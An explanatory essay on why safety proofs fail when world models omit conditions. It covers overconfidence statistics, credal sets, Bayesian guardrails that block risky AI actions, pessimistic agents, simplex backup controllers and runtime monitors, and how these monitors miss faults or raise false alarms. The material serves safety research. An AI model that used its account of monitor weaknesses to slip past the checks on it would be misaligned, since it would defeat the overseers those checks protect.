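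His physics data consisted of 79 pairs for elementary particles, 185 for the magnetism of atomic nuclei and 76 for the scattering of neutrons. Between 15 and 30 per cent of the errors exceeded two standard deviations, compared with about 5 per cent in a normal distribution. About 5 per cent exceeded four standard deviations, some 700 times as many as a normal distribution predicts. Repeated measurements of uranium in soil at a former weapons plant in Ohio showed a similar pattern.

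Forecasts did worse when Shlyakhter checked the United Nations' 1973 population projections for 1985 and US energy projections for 1990. The energy forecasters made smaller errors in 1987 than in 1983 because 1990 was closer, but they also stated narrower ranges, so the actual values fell outside those ranges about as often.

He described the results with a curve whose single parameter, u, measures how badly people tend to understate their errors. A value of 0 gives the bell curve. The fitted value was about 1 for measurements and about 3 for population and energy projections. For measurements, a u of 1 widens the 95 per cent range from 1.96 standard deviations on either side to about 3.8. For projections, his approximate formula gives about 8.

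Suppose a planner forecasts peak demand of 60,000 MW with a standard deviation of 2,000 MW:

| Correction | 95 per cent range for demand |
|---|---|
| None | 56,000–64,000 MW |
| As for physical measurements | 52,000–68,000 MW |
| As for population and energy projections | 44,000–76,000 MW |

The correction can also apply to error factors. If the error factor of five in the 1975 reactor study had marked a 95 per cent range, the correction for measurements would raise it to about 23.

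A wider forecast range can cover a condition that nobody has identified, but only if that condition affects a quantity the model already includes. For example, a wide enough demand forecast covers high demand whatever its cause.

Shlyakhter's method assumes that today's modellers are as overconfident as the people in some earlier record, so its results depend heavily on which record is used. A grid forecast could count as an engineering measurement or an energy projection, and treating it as a projection more than doubles the width of its uncertainty range. Shlyakhter also discarded every error above ten standard deviations to keep major mistakes out of the data, which left 114 of the 164 countries in the population study. That cutoff makes sense for studying ordinary overconfidence, but a condition that nobody modelled is likely to produce the kind of error he removed.

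### Asking experts

If there is no useful record, somebody has to judge the chance of an omission. Experts can take account of things that a count of past events ignores, such as a new design or a rushed review. But when psychologists ask experts and lay people for ranges that should contain the true answer 98 per cent of the time, 20 to 45 per cent of the true answers typically fall outside those ranges. Judging how much one has failed to imagine is probably harder than these tests, which use questions with known answers.

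Training and better questions may reduce the overconfidence. A commenter in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), a statistics blog discussion, reads the research as showing that the problem is psychological, so that no mathematical correction will work consistently but changing how people make their judgements might help a lot. If that is right, Shlyakhter's factors would be less reliable for personal judgements than for the published measurements he studied.

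Relying on experts assumes that people who judge familiar matters well will also judge unfamiliar ones well. Nobody can check this directly for the small probabilities that safety guarantees need. If an expert puts the chance of a serious omission at one in a thousand, supporting that claim with 95 per cent confidence would take about 3,000 comparable models without a single serious omission. Few fields have that many models, and none could be sure of having found every omission. An expert's figure is still better than the zero implied by a model with no reserve, but it shouldn't be given the same authority as the proof it is attached to.

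### When somebody discovers what was missing

If someone identifies the missing condition, the modellers have to give it a probability and adjust the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* give the example of a newly discovered disease. Doctors had included it under "something else" when they considered what was causing their patients' symptoms, and they now list it separately.

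The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed *reverse Bayesianism*, a rule that keeps the probabilities of existing possibilities in the same ratio when a new one is added. If doctors gave 60 per cent to one disease and 40 per cent to another, and then decide that a new disease deserves 20 per cent, the old figures shrink to 48 and 32 per cent, which is still a ratio of three to two. The rule doesn't determine the new disease's 20 per cent, but it lets the doctors keep what they had learned about the first two.

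The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson object that a newly discovered possibility can be relevant to the old ones, in which case the ratios between the old ones' probabilities should change. In the hospital example, when the engineers treated generator failures as independent, losing exactly one generator was 198 times as likely as losing both. Once they learn about frost, losing both is about twice as likely as losing exactly one. Both outcomes were on the original list, so keeping the old ratio would preserve the engineers' mistake.

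Defenders of the rule can answer that it applies only at the moment of discovery, before anyone considers what frost does to fuel, and that ordinary Bayesian updating handles any later changes in probability. That answers the objection but makes the rule of little use here, since the engineers care about frost only because it changes the odds of losing both machines.

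## Sets of probability distributions and the omissions they can cover

A catch-all assigns one probability to everything missing from the list of outcomes. A credal set keeps the same list but contains many distributions over it, so modellers can express doubt about the listed outcomes without settling on one number. The invented hospital's credal set missed the true distribution because every distribution in it treated the two generators as independent. Researchers have developed several ways to build sets that are more likely to include the true distribution, but each needs an assumption that modellers cannot check using the set itself.

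### What the verifier has to assume

A verifier given a credal set has to show that the safety requirement holds for every distribution in it. Usually it only needs to find the worst one and check that. Suppose a reservoir's owners accept a flood risk of one in 1,000 a year. If the worst distribution in the set gives a risk of one in 1,500, all the others meet the limit too. The real reservoir then meets it as long as the true distribution is somewhere in the set, even if nobody knows which one it is.

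Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, state the condition that makes this argument work. They study controllers that learn by trial and must not cause an accident while learning. Write f(x, u) for the state that really follows when the controller takes action u in state x, and F(x, u) for the set of next states that the model considers possible. They call the model *well-calibrated* if:

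f(x, u) ∈ F(x, u) for every state x and every action u

The model must allow for whatever actually happens. Forecasters use "well-calibrated" to mean something else, so *containment condition* is a clearer name for this requirement. Yang and colleagues use sets of states without probabilities because they want to rule out even improbable accidents.

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives a version with probabilities. For each action *a*, the model M specifies a credal set M(*a*) of probability distributions over the next observation. The real environment is consistent with the model if, after every possible history, the true distribution of the next observation lies in M(*a*). The environment may use a different member of the set each time, for any reason, including in response to what the AI system did earlier.

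No one can prove from a model alone that it meets the containment condition. Suppose a tank's pump removes up to 12 litres a minute, and the model allows any inflow from 0 to 10. A verifier proves that the tank never overflows. Two towns have identical tanks, but the inflow never exceeds 10 litres a minute in one, while a rare storm brings 15 in the other. The model, the requirement and the proof are the same for both towns, so the certificate is too. The modellers could state that the true inflow is always in range, but the verifier would treat that as one more premise. Measurements can refute the model, since a single reading of 15 proves it wrong, but they cannot confirm it, because ten years of readings below 10 are possible in either town.

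The condition also has to hold for states and actions that nobody has tried. Yang and colleagues prove that data from inside a safe zone can enlarge the zone only if the designers assume some form of continuity, a limit on how much the result can change when the state or action changes a little. If one extra notch on a valve can change a water level by at most 2 centimetres, and notch 5 gave 30 centimetres, then notch 6 must give between 28 and 32. This reasoning fails when there is a sharp threshold. The South Australian wind turbines rode through several voltage dips and stopped at the next one, so a limit fitted to their earlier responses would have ruled out the stop.

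### Weighing plausible theories

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, build their set from evidence. Their guardrail is a program that would block an AI system's proposed action if the chance of harm were too high. It starts with a list of theories about how the world works, weights each one, and updates the weights by Bayes' theorem as observations come in. They compare the list to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, although nobody knows which. A majority vote could go against that member, but acting on the most pessimistic member's estimate of the chance of harm is safe, because the right member's estimate cannot be higher.

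An unlimited committee would always include someone who predicts disaster, so the guardrail drops the least plausible theories. It ranks them by weight and keeps a theory only if it holds at least a share α of the combined weight of itself and everything above it. In this invented example, α is 0.4 per cent:

| Theory | Weight now | Share of the weight down to this row | Predicted chance of harm | Kept? |
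|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 100% | 0.01% | Yes |
| B | 0.09 | 9.1% | 0.1% | Yes |
| C | 0.009 | 0.9% | 2% | Yes |
| D | 0.001 | 0.1% | 50% | No |

The guardrail's bound is 2 per cent, the highest figure among the theories it kept. The weighted average of all four theories is about 0.09 per cent. If the limit were 1 per cent, a guardrail that used the average would therefore allow the action, even though the bound is over the limit and would block it.

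Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm never exceeds this bound at any time or for any action, provided that:

α < δ × (starting weight of the true theory)

The proof works because the true theory produced the observations, so they seldom count heavily against it. The probability that its weight ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ. In the example, 95 per cent confidence means a δ of 0.05, which requires the true theory to have started with a weight above 8 per cent. If it started with only 0.01 per cent, α would have to be below 0.0005 per cent. The guardrail would then keep theory D, and the bound would be 50 per cent.

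If the true theory is not on the list, its starting weight is zero, and no positive α is small enough for the theorem to give any guarantee. For independent observations, Bengio and colleagues point out that the weights settle on whichever listed theories come closest to the truth. Closeness here means predicting ordinary data well, so a theory of the Texas grid could predict well through many mild winters and still be badly wrong about a freeze. They name this as an open problem and hope that later bounds will need only partial explanations of the world.

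### An agent that avoids whatever has never happened

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) is the most direct attempt to handle unknown unknowns. It describes an idealised agent that weights world models by the evidence for them. At each step, the agent takes the most probable models until they cover a fraction β of the total weight, say 95 per cent. It then chooses the plan with the best worst-case result across those models. The agent hands the decision to a mentor, which may be a person or an existing policy that people trust, when the mentor seems likely to do much better or when every plan has a worst case of zero reward.

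Their main safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened, such as a kind of accident that the designers haven't thought of. With probability at least

1 − (1 − β) / w

the agent never brings about E for the first time. Only an action chosen by the mentor can do that. The number w is the starting weight of a particular model, which is a pessimistic twin of the truth. The twin agrees with the true model about everything until E happens, and then predicts zero reward for ever.

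As long as E hasn't happened, no observation can distinguish the twin from the truth, so the twin stays among the models that the agent consults if β is close enough to 1. Any plan that causes E then has a worst case of zero, so the agent either picks another plan or calls the mentor. Nobody has to write down E, because the class of models contains a twin for every event of a certain complexity.

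This works only if the agent is extremely pessimistic. If the twin starts with a weight of one in a million, 99 per cent confidence requires a β of at least 0.99999999. The theorem also assumes that the true environment is one of the agent's models. Cohen and Hutter can make that assumption nearly harmless by including every world model that a computer could simulate, but nobody could run such an agent. They offer a practical algorithm only for very simple classes of model, and hope that approximations will keep some of the benefit.

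The theorem has two further limits that matter for infrastructure. First, E has to be something a program could work out from the agent's record of actions and observations, even if nobody writes the program, so harm that leaves no trace in that record may fall outside the theorem. Second, the guarantee covers only what the agent does. If a tsunami is about to flood a plant whatever the agent chooses, every plan has a worst case of zero, so the agent calls the mentor, and the theorem holds even though the plant floods.

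### Hypotheses that describe part of the world

Both of these designs need the list to include a complete and correct description of the world. Diffractor and Vanessa, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, argue that a real learner can never have one. The world contains the learner, and perhaps other agents at least as complex, so an exact description would be too large for the learner to compute with. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* presents *infra-Bayesianism* as a framework for learners that cannot include the true environment among their initial hypotheses. The framework grew out of mathematician Vanessa Kosoy's research agenda.

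In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can describe one feature of the world and leave the rest open. Diffractor and Vanessa give the example of a stream of binary digits in which every other digit is 0. The hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions with that property, so the remaining digits can be anything. The learner assumes that an opponent called Murphy will settle whatever the hypothesis leaves open in the way that does the most damage.

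A partial hypothesis about a power grid might be that a battery delivers 50 MW within a second of a signal and that demand can take any value up to 400 MW. This doesn't require a theory of how people use electricity. Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot that can predict furniture with ordinary probabilities but has only a set of distributions for people, whose behaviour may depend on how the robot treated them before.

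This weakens the containment condition without removing it. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, still assume that one of the learner's hypotheses is true of the environment. A learner could always satisfy that assumption by including the hypothesis that anything can happen, but that hypothesis guarantees nothing better than the worst possible result. A useful hypothesis must be true and also rule something out. In the grid example, a battery that fails in the cold makes the hypothesis false, no matter how wide a range of demand the hypothesis allows.

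The promise also differs from the other guarantees. For each hypothesis, Kosoy and Pathak calculate a value, which is the highest average reward that an action can secure even against Murphy. The learner's *regret* is its total shortfall from the true hypothesis's value over T rounds, and it grows roughly as the square root of T. If regret equalled the square root of T, the learner would fall short by 100 units of reward over 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round.

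One terrible round among 10,000 hardly changes a total of this kind if the reward scale has a floor, so the total can hide a disaster. Kosoy and Pathak's introductory algorithm also learns by optimism. It chooses the action whose worst case looks best on a generous reading of the evidence, and it tries actions whose effects it hasn't yet learned. Cohen and Hutter's agent is designed to avoid such experiments. Optimism makes sense in a learning problem where mistakes do little harm, but a grid controller would need a separate rule to keep its experiments safe.

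Infra-Bayesian learners also know the full list of outcomes from the start. Kosoy's earlier paper, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), observes that any regret bound for an extended list of outcomes also applies to the original list. Modellers can therefore add variables they merely suspect are relevant without invalidating the guarantee, although the bound may be looser. They can't apply a bound for the original list to an extended one, so somebody still has to think of the missing variable.

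Computation is another obstacle. Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient algorithm for a case in which each hypothesis is a set of linear equations about average outcomes. Several small generalisations of this case are NP-hard, so computer scientists do not expect any efficient algorithm to solve them in general.

### An interval for what has not happened yet

Statisticians have a simpler construction for repeated events. *Direct Nonparametric Predictive Inference Classification Trees* (2021) traces it to the statistician Peter Walley, who introduced the *imprecise Dirichlet model* in 1996. Suppose each of N trials ended in one of several categories, and n of them ended in the category of interest. The estimated probability that the next trial will do so is:

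(n + s × t) / (N + s)

The number s acts as a count of imaginary extra trials, and t is the fraction of them in the category. A standard Bayesian analysis picks one value of t. Walley allowed every value from 0 to 1, which produces a credal set. For a category that has never occurred, n is 0 and the probability lies between 0 and s/(N + s). *A Survey on Uncertainty Reasoning and Quantification for Decision Making* (2022) reports that Walley suggested an s of at most 2. With s = 2 and 1,000 trials, the upper probability for such a category is 2/1,002, or about 0.2 per cent.

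The category can be "anything not on our list". The model then gives this category a probability interval based on experience, and the interval doesn't depend on how many categories the analysts have named. However, the interval shrinks slowly. Lowering the upper probability to one in a million takes about two million trials, which no dam or reactor design will ever accumulate.

The interval also depends on what counts as a trial. The Edenville Dam stood for about 95 years. If each year is a trial, the upper probability of a wholly new kind of failure in the next year is 2/97, or about 2 per cent. But the dam failed when its lake rose 0.9 metres above the old record. If only earlier occasions with the lake that high count as trials, then N = 0, the formula gives 2/2, and the interval runs from 0 to 100 per cent. The wider interval better reflects how little was known about that day, but to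 use it the reviewers would have had to recognise that ordinary years were poor evidence about a record lake level.

Troffaes, Walter and Kelly (2013), in *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models*, apply Walley's model to redundant equipment. They estimate the fractions of failures that disable one component, two components, and so on, grouping all causes together without naming them. A frost that stops two generators counts as a double failure. If a shared cause has already produced failures, the estimate includes them even if no investigator identified the cause.

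Their example has four redundant components and 36 recorded failures, of which 35 disabled one component and one disabled two. None disabled all four. The analyst's prior estimate is that at most 0.5 per cent of failures would do so:

| Choice of model | Upper estimate for the share of failures that disable all four |
|---|---|
| At most 0.5% beforehand, s = 2 | Less than 0.03% |
| At most 0.5% beforehand, s from 1 to 10 | 0.11% |
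| No prior limit, s = 2 | 5.3% |

The last figure follows from Walley's formula. Troffaes and colleagues reject the first because 36 failures are far too few to justify such confidence. They suggest choosing the largest s by asking how many single failures in a row would persuade the analyst to halve the upper estimate for multiple failures. The question is sensible, but answering it takes judgement, and the bounds here differ by a factor of about 200 with the same data.

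### Bounding effects without naming causes

None of these constructions finds a missing cause. The best argument for credal sets is that safety may not require finding it, because a model can bound how much something changes without representing why it changes.

Suppose that the voltage at a substation must stay between 380 and 420 kV. Once a minute, a controller reads the voltage v and applies a correction u of up to 20 kV either way. Everything else that happens during the minute adds a disturbance d:

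next voltage = v + u + d, with d anywhere from −5 to +5 kV

Each minute, the controller brings the voltage to between 385 and 415 kV, which takes a correction of at most 5 kV from any permitted starting point. Whatever the disturbance then does, the voltage ends the minute between 380 and 420 kV, so the next minute also starts from a permitted point. The controller therefore keeps the voltage in range indefinitely.

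The proof does not depend on what causes the disturbances or whether they follow a pattern. If a factory's new software disconnects the factory without warning and the voltage rises by 3 kV, the proof covers the event even though nobody had heard of the software. The hospital's bound that did not assume independence works in the same way, as does the N-1 rule for the loss of a single element. Critics who say that a model can cover only what its builders imagined overlook these successes against unknown unknowns.

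The proof can still fail in several ways:

- **The effect is too large.** Three power stations disconnect within the same minute, each raising the voltage by 3 kV. From 415 kV the voltage reaches 424.
- **The cause also disables the correction.** A fault freezes the control equipment at 415 kV. Two disturbances of 5 kV in a row then bring the voltage to 425. The modellers left the disturbance open but assumed that the controller's own equipment would work.
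- **The harm takes another route.** The voltage stays at 400 kV while the grid's frequency collapses and customers lose power. Every statement in the proof is true, because none of them concerns frequency.

In the terms used for the infrastructure failures, the first two cases are fixed assumptions. The modellers could widen the set to cover them by raising the 5 kV limit and allowing the correction to fail. The frequency collapse is a missing variable, so no range of voltages can cover it.

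A limit on effects also needs a basis, and the firmest limits come from physical size. South Australia's wind farms were producing 883 MW before the 2016 blackout, so they could not have lost more than that, whatever their software did. They actually lost 456 MW. A model that allowed any loss up to the total would have covered the event even if it left out dip counters.

Limits taken from records are weaker. The Japanese tsunami modellers set their largest earthquakes a little above the largest known ones, and the magnitude 9 rupture was larger than the maximum in every branch. They could set a limit without knowing what would trigger an earthquake, but the right maximum size turned out to be just as hard to know.

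### The cost of wider sets

Modellers who distrust a limit can raise it, but each increase leaves the controller less freedom. In the substation example, the safe range of targets narrows as the allowed disturbance grows:

| Largest disturbance allowed | Voltages the controller may aim for |
|---|---|
| 5 kV | 385–415 kV |
| 10 kV | 390–410 kV |
| 20 kV | Exactly 400 kV |
| 25 kV | None |

At 25 kV the verifier rejects every action, including doing nothing. Likewise, an operator cannot use a credal set that contains every distribution, because it only bounds each action's chance of harm between 0 and 1.

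Covering the loss of all 883 MW of South Australian wind power would have been expensive too. Imports from Victoria were already 613 MW, so replacing the wind power through the same link would have raised the flow to almost 1,500 MW, and the link disconnected at around 900 MW. The operator would have had to run much less wind power or keep far more gas generation ready every day to guard against an event it had no particular reason to expect.

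Bengio and colleagues measured this trade-off in a simulated game. An agent chose repeatedly among ten levers, each with its own average payout, and the machine exploded if a payout passed a threshold. The 1,024 candidate theories of the payouts always included the true one. When α was near 1, the guardrail kept few theories and rarely blocked anything, so the agent died often. It blocked almost every action when α was near 0, so the agent seldom died but earned little. At intermediate values, the guardrail did about as well as a simpler one that used the weighted average.

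That result is discouraging for such a small world. With 1,024 equally likely theories, the theorem guarantees nothing unless α is below about 0.001, and the guardrail was already very cautious at small values of α. The bound held more often than the theorem guarantees, so a designer might be able to use a larger α. But that choice would rely on experiments instead of the proof, and for large α the guardrail usually underestimated the danger of the riskier actions.

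More data can ease the conflict by narrowing the set. In Yang and colleagues' method, the controller explores only where every outcome the model allows is safe. The observations then rule out some of those outcomes, which makes a larger area safe to explore. These two steps repeat until neither the model nor the safe area can improve. On standard control tasks, the safe area grew within a few rounds and the controller never broke a safety constraint. The method works only if the containment condition holds at the start and the assumed continuity is real.

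Cohen and Hutter let a mentor take the risk of trying new things. In the long run, their agent does at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often. This keeps extreme caution from paralysing the agent, but its safety then depends on the mentor's judgement about novel actions, and the mentor may overlook the same things the designers did.

### Has the problem only moved?

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the software researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model only moves the difficulty of safety "around a bit". Someone still has to show that the model matches reality closely enough, and reality is partly unknown as well as complicated. His example is a proposal to require proof that each sequence a DNA synthesis machine produces is harmless to humans. Biologists don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does, so he thinks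 such a proof would need centuries of progress. Other critics add that predicting a new virus's effects would mean simulating whole human bodies for years, with data that nobody can collect.

Advocates of guaranteed safe AI answer that a model can be true without being exact. A model that only bounds the temperature below 50 degrees can be right about every day of the year without predicting the temperature on any of them. They call this *sound overapproximation*, meaning that the model allows everything that can happen, and usually much more. For DNA synthesis, they suggest refusing to produce a virus's sequence if any protein the virus makes could help it enter a human cell. This would also block some useful gene therapies, which they accept for the sake of caution.

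This answers the demand for a perfect simulation. The substation proof needs no account of what moves the voltage, and a check on cell entry needs no account of how an illness develops. But a "sound" model is simply one that meets the containment condition. Advocates have shown what such a model would achieve, while Hatfield-Dodds asks how anyone would know they had one. In the DNA case, a sequence could encode a toxin that harms people without any virus entering their cells, and the check would pass it unless somebody had thought of toxins.

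Advocates and critics disagree partly because they have different fields in mind. Advocates concede that their method suits systems that scientists understand well, such as electricity grids, and is poorly suited to open-ended conversation or the behaviour of individual people. Critics reply that the most serious dangers from AI involve people. The advocates have the better argument where physical limits are firm, as with the output of a wind farm, but their argument weakens as the limits depend more on records or expert opinion.

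Advocates also reply that every approach to safety rests on beliefs that could be false. This is also true of threat modelling, which Hatfield-Dodds prefers and in which people list what worries them and explain why it would or wouldn't be a problem. The Edenville reviewers did something very similar, and their list didn't include sand that liquefies without an earthquake. Testing has the same weakness because it assumes that conditions in use will resemble those in the test.

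The methods share this weakness but are not necessarily equally exposed to it. A certificate is useful because it lets people do things they would otherwise avoid. Dalrymple's article on blackouts, for instance, proposes running grids closer to their limits once an AI system has proved its actions safe. If the model turns out to have omitted something, the grid has less margin to cope with it than it had before the proof. An operator who keeps the old margin and uses the proof as an extra check risks much less if the containment condition fails, but also gives up most of the savings.

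## Detecting during operation that the model is wrong

If a world model leaves something out, observations may expose the error once the system is running. In the earlier example of two towns with identical tanks, one inflow reading above the assumed limit would prove the model wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest a second safeguard, a *runtime monitor*, which compares observations with the model's predictions during operation and triggers a fallback when they disagree. The simplest fallback is to switch the AI system off, but a self-driving car on a motorway would still need steering, so systems like that need a trustworthy backup that can bring them to a safe state.

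### Handing control to a backup

Engineers have a standard design for this, the *simplex architecture*, which *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) described as 20 years old. An advanced controller does the normal work, and nobody has to prove it is safe. A simpler baseline controller performs less well but can keep the system out of danger. A decision module switches between them.

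The decision module cannot just check whether the next state is safe, because physical systems take time to respond. Suppose a reservoir overflows at 10 metres, and its level rises 0.3 metres a minute while the inlet valve is open. The backup can only close the valve, which takes three minutes. If we assume for simplicity that water enters at the full rate until the valve shuts, the level rises another 0.9 metres while it closes.

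*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) calls a command *recoverable* if the backup could still save the system afterwards. The module allows only commands that pass this check. For example, at 8.7 metres, the advanced controller commands another minute of filling. The level would reach 9.0, and the backup could still stop it at 9.9, so the module allows the command. A minute later, the controller issues the same command. The level would reach only 9.3, but by then the backup could not stop it below 10.2, so the module rejects the command and switches to the backup immediately.

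In the original design, engineers must prove in advance that the baseline controller is safe, which is difficult for complicated systems. Mehmood and colleagues replace that proof with a check at every step:

1. The advanced controller proposes its next command.
2. The baseline controller writes a plan that starts with that command and ends in a state the system can stay in, such as a car stopped at the roadside.
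3. The decision module simulates the plan under every disturbance that the model allows.
4. If the plan is safe throughout, the module stores it and carries out the first command.
5. If the plan is unsafe, or the simulation takes too long, the module carries out the next command of the plan it stored earlier.

The system provably stays safe whatever the two controllers propose, as long as it starts with a safe plan and the module accepts only safe ones. In one simulation, neural networks had to steer 15 F-16s across a circle. Two collided when the networks flew alone, but under this architecture all the aircraft stayed at least 1,500 feet apart.

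The theorem protects against a bad controller but not against a bad model, because the simulation in the third step uses the model. Mehmood and colleagues acknowledge that such checks need an accurate model. If rust has slowed the reservoir's valve so that it takes four minutes to close, the module will make the same decisions as before, and the level will reach 10.2 metres. The advocates of guaranteed safe AI therefore need the decision module to hand over also when readings show that the model is wrong.

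### Proofs that expire

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest deploying an AI system for a limited period. If the verifier has not approved it again by the end of that period, the system shuts down or moves to a safe mode. Shorter periods make the proof easier because it has to cover fewer steps.

Short proof periods make the guarantee look better than it is. If the chance of model error is one in a million per one-minute step, the formula (1 − ε)ⁿ gives a guarantee of 99.994 per cent for an hour and 59 per cent for a year. But a year has 8,760 hours, and multiplying the hourly guarantees together gives 59 per cent again. Renewal reduces the risk only if engineers use the time between proofs to compare the model with new readings and correct it. Running the verifier again with the same model will repeat the same mistake. Repeating the N-1 check every few minutes would not have revealed the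 dip counters in South Australia's turbines, because every run would have used turbine models without them.

### What has to go right

A monitor can protect a system from a condition nobody modelled if the condition leaves a measurable trace, the trace appears early enough, the backup is safe in that condition, and the operator can tolerate the false alarms.

The reservoir's rusty valve leaves no trace while it stays open, because every reading still agrees with the model. The first sign of trouble comes when the backup needs the valve to close. South Australia's dip counters also left no trace in normal operation. Engineers can sometimes create a trace, for instance by closing the valve once a week and timing it, but they have to suspect the valve first.

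Some failures leave no time to act. The slope at Edenville slid away in less than ten seconds, too fast for any controller to have lowered the lake.

The backup also has to work in the conditions that made the main system fail. At Fukushima the diesel generators were the backup for the grid, and the tsunami flooded them. In Texas the fallback was to cut off customers, which stopped some of the equipment that supplied gas to power plants. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, in their example of a self-driving car, that the backup should have its own world model with weaker assumptions about the surroundings. That is good advice, but a grid cannot pull over to the roadside as a car can, and any fallback that keeps customers supplied still depends on lines, power stations and software.

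### Seconds and false alarms

A monitor that takes a reading every 4 seconds and needs three abnormal readings in a row before it acts will take 12 seconds to confirm a problem that starts just after a reading. South Australia lost 456 MW of generation in under seven seconds, so this monitor would have been too slow. In the Iberian blackout, 22 seconds passed between the first disconnection and the loss of synchrony with the rest of Europe. If the monitor had recognised the first disconnection as abnormal, the backup would have had about ten seconds to act.

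The monitor could act on a single reading instead, but that brings more false alarms. At one reading every four seconds, the monitor takes 21,600 readings a day. If one normal reading in 10,000 looks abnormal, it raises about two false alarms a day. At ten readings a second, the same error rate produces about 86.

Waiting for three readings almost eliminates false alarms if the errors are independent, because the chance of three in a row is then one in a trillion. But a drifting sensor gives the same wrong value every time, so its errors are not independent. If one in ten of the original false alarms comes from a fault that lasts past the third reading, the operator still gets a false alarm about every five days. If the model is seriously wrong once in ten years, that is nearly 800 false alarms for each real one, and the operator may well switch the monitor off.

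### Tests on robots

Researchers have recently tested monitors on *learned* world models, which a neural network learns from recorded data. Most of these tests use robots, because a robot can fail repeatedly without much harm.

Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, recorded a two-armed robot plugging in cables in a data centre while a technician steered it remotely. They trained a world model only on successful runs. At each moment, the model predicted what the robot's cameras and joint sensors would show next and gave a measure of its uncertainty. A monitor flagged a run if that uncertainty passed a threshold, which the researchers set using other successful runs.

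The monitor flagged 95.1 per cent of failed runs and passed 87.9 per cent of normal ones, averaged over 32 ways of choosing the runs that set the threshold. This is encouraging because the model's training data contained no failures. However, the test included only nine failed runs and seven normal ones, so one more miss would lower the detection rate by 11 percentage points. Most of the failures were also of one kind, a dropped cable. False alarms are another limitation. If each run took two minutes, a robot working without a break would trigger nearly four an hour. That may be acceptable when the response is to pause and look at a cable, but a power station could not switch to its backup that often.

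The monitor responds to anything unfamiliar, whether or not it is dangerous. Ward and colleagues warn that a harmless change, such as a different background colour, may trigger it. Uncertainty also rose during ordinary attempts to grasp a cable, because such attempts were a small part of the training data.

Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, measured how far a model's predictions were from what then happened. They increased gravity by half for a simulated walking figure, and the error rose each time the figure fell. The error also peaked clearly when they hit a real quadcopter with a broomstick. They give no detection rates, and report that some changes "could not be distinguished from noise".

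One of their simulations shows how an average can hide a fault. While a robot arm picked up a ball normally, the average error peaked at about 1.5. When the researchers later tripled the elbow's gear ratio, the joint turned too far and the average error rose from about 0.4 to 1.0. An alarm set above the normal peak would have missed the fault, although the prediction for the elbow's speed was visibly wrong. Engineers could monitor each variable separately, but each one would add another source of false alarms. The method is also slow to respond, because it predicts 16 steps ahead and can calculate the error only after those steps have happened.

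Long tasks are harder to monitor. In *Foresight*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on successful and failed runs of robot tasks. They scored it by averaging the share of failures it caught and the share of successes it passed, so guessing would score 0.5. The detector scored 0.94 on simulated tasks of about 250 steps but 0.78 on household tasks of about 8,600 steps. Both scores use the threshold that worked best in testing, but an operator would have to choose a threshold beforehand.

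An alarm still needs interpretation. In *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026), a safety researcher at the University of York argues that a vehicle has to notice when visibility or road conditions leave the range its designers assumed, and also work out what the change means for safe driving. Domberg and Schildbach warn against treating prediction error as a direct measure of danger. For a car, they suggest giving more weight to sideways errors than to errors in forward position, because forward errors are easier to correct.

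### Why several models can agree and be wrong

Many designers use an *ensemble*, a group of models trained for the same task, and treat disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. Unlike comparing predictions with readings, this method can reveal uncertainty about an action before anyone takes it. The method works only if the models make different mistakes.

Suppose five models predict the temperature of a power transformer from its load and the air temperature. The cooling fan has always worked, so none of them has an input for it. One day the fan stops. The load and the weather look ordinary, so all five models predict about 70 degrees, while the transformer heats up to 95. Because the models agree, the ensemble's stated uncertainty is close to zero. A thermometer would reveal the error, but only once the transformer had started to overheat.

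Models can also agree when the input is obviously unusual. They usually share a design and training data, so they tend to extrapolate in the same way to conditions the data doesn't cover. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) points out that models which converge on similar solutions will produce narrow uncertainty estimates even if their shared prediction is wrong.

Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested a published ensemble of five predictors for a four-legged robot. A band of one standard deviation should contain about 68 per cent of real outcomes, but at 100 steps, or two seconds ahead, it contained 4.6 per cent. The five predictors shared most of their network, so they could disagree only about information that the shared part passed on. The software also started each predictor's next step from the group's average prediction, which kept their predictions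 close together. Letting each one continue from its own prediction raised coverage to 33 per cent.

Larger disagreement within the ensemble still usually went with larger error, which would be enough for a monitor with a well-chosen threshold. But this relationship may fail where monitoring matters most. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) reports a correlation between disagreement and error of 0.678 in situations close to the training task, but only 0.027 under random behaviour.

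*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) shows one reason an ensemble can agree on a wrong prediction. The experiments used simulated bodies such as a running cheetah. When models that learn from camera images were started in unfamiliar states, their predictions tended to drift back towards familiar ones. The ensemble then agreed again, even as the predictions moved further from what the real system would have done. It is as if a model of a skidding car soon predicted that the car would be driving normally. Models that work directly from positions and speeds tended instead to become unstable in unfamiliar states, which at least produced high uncertainty.

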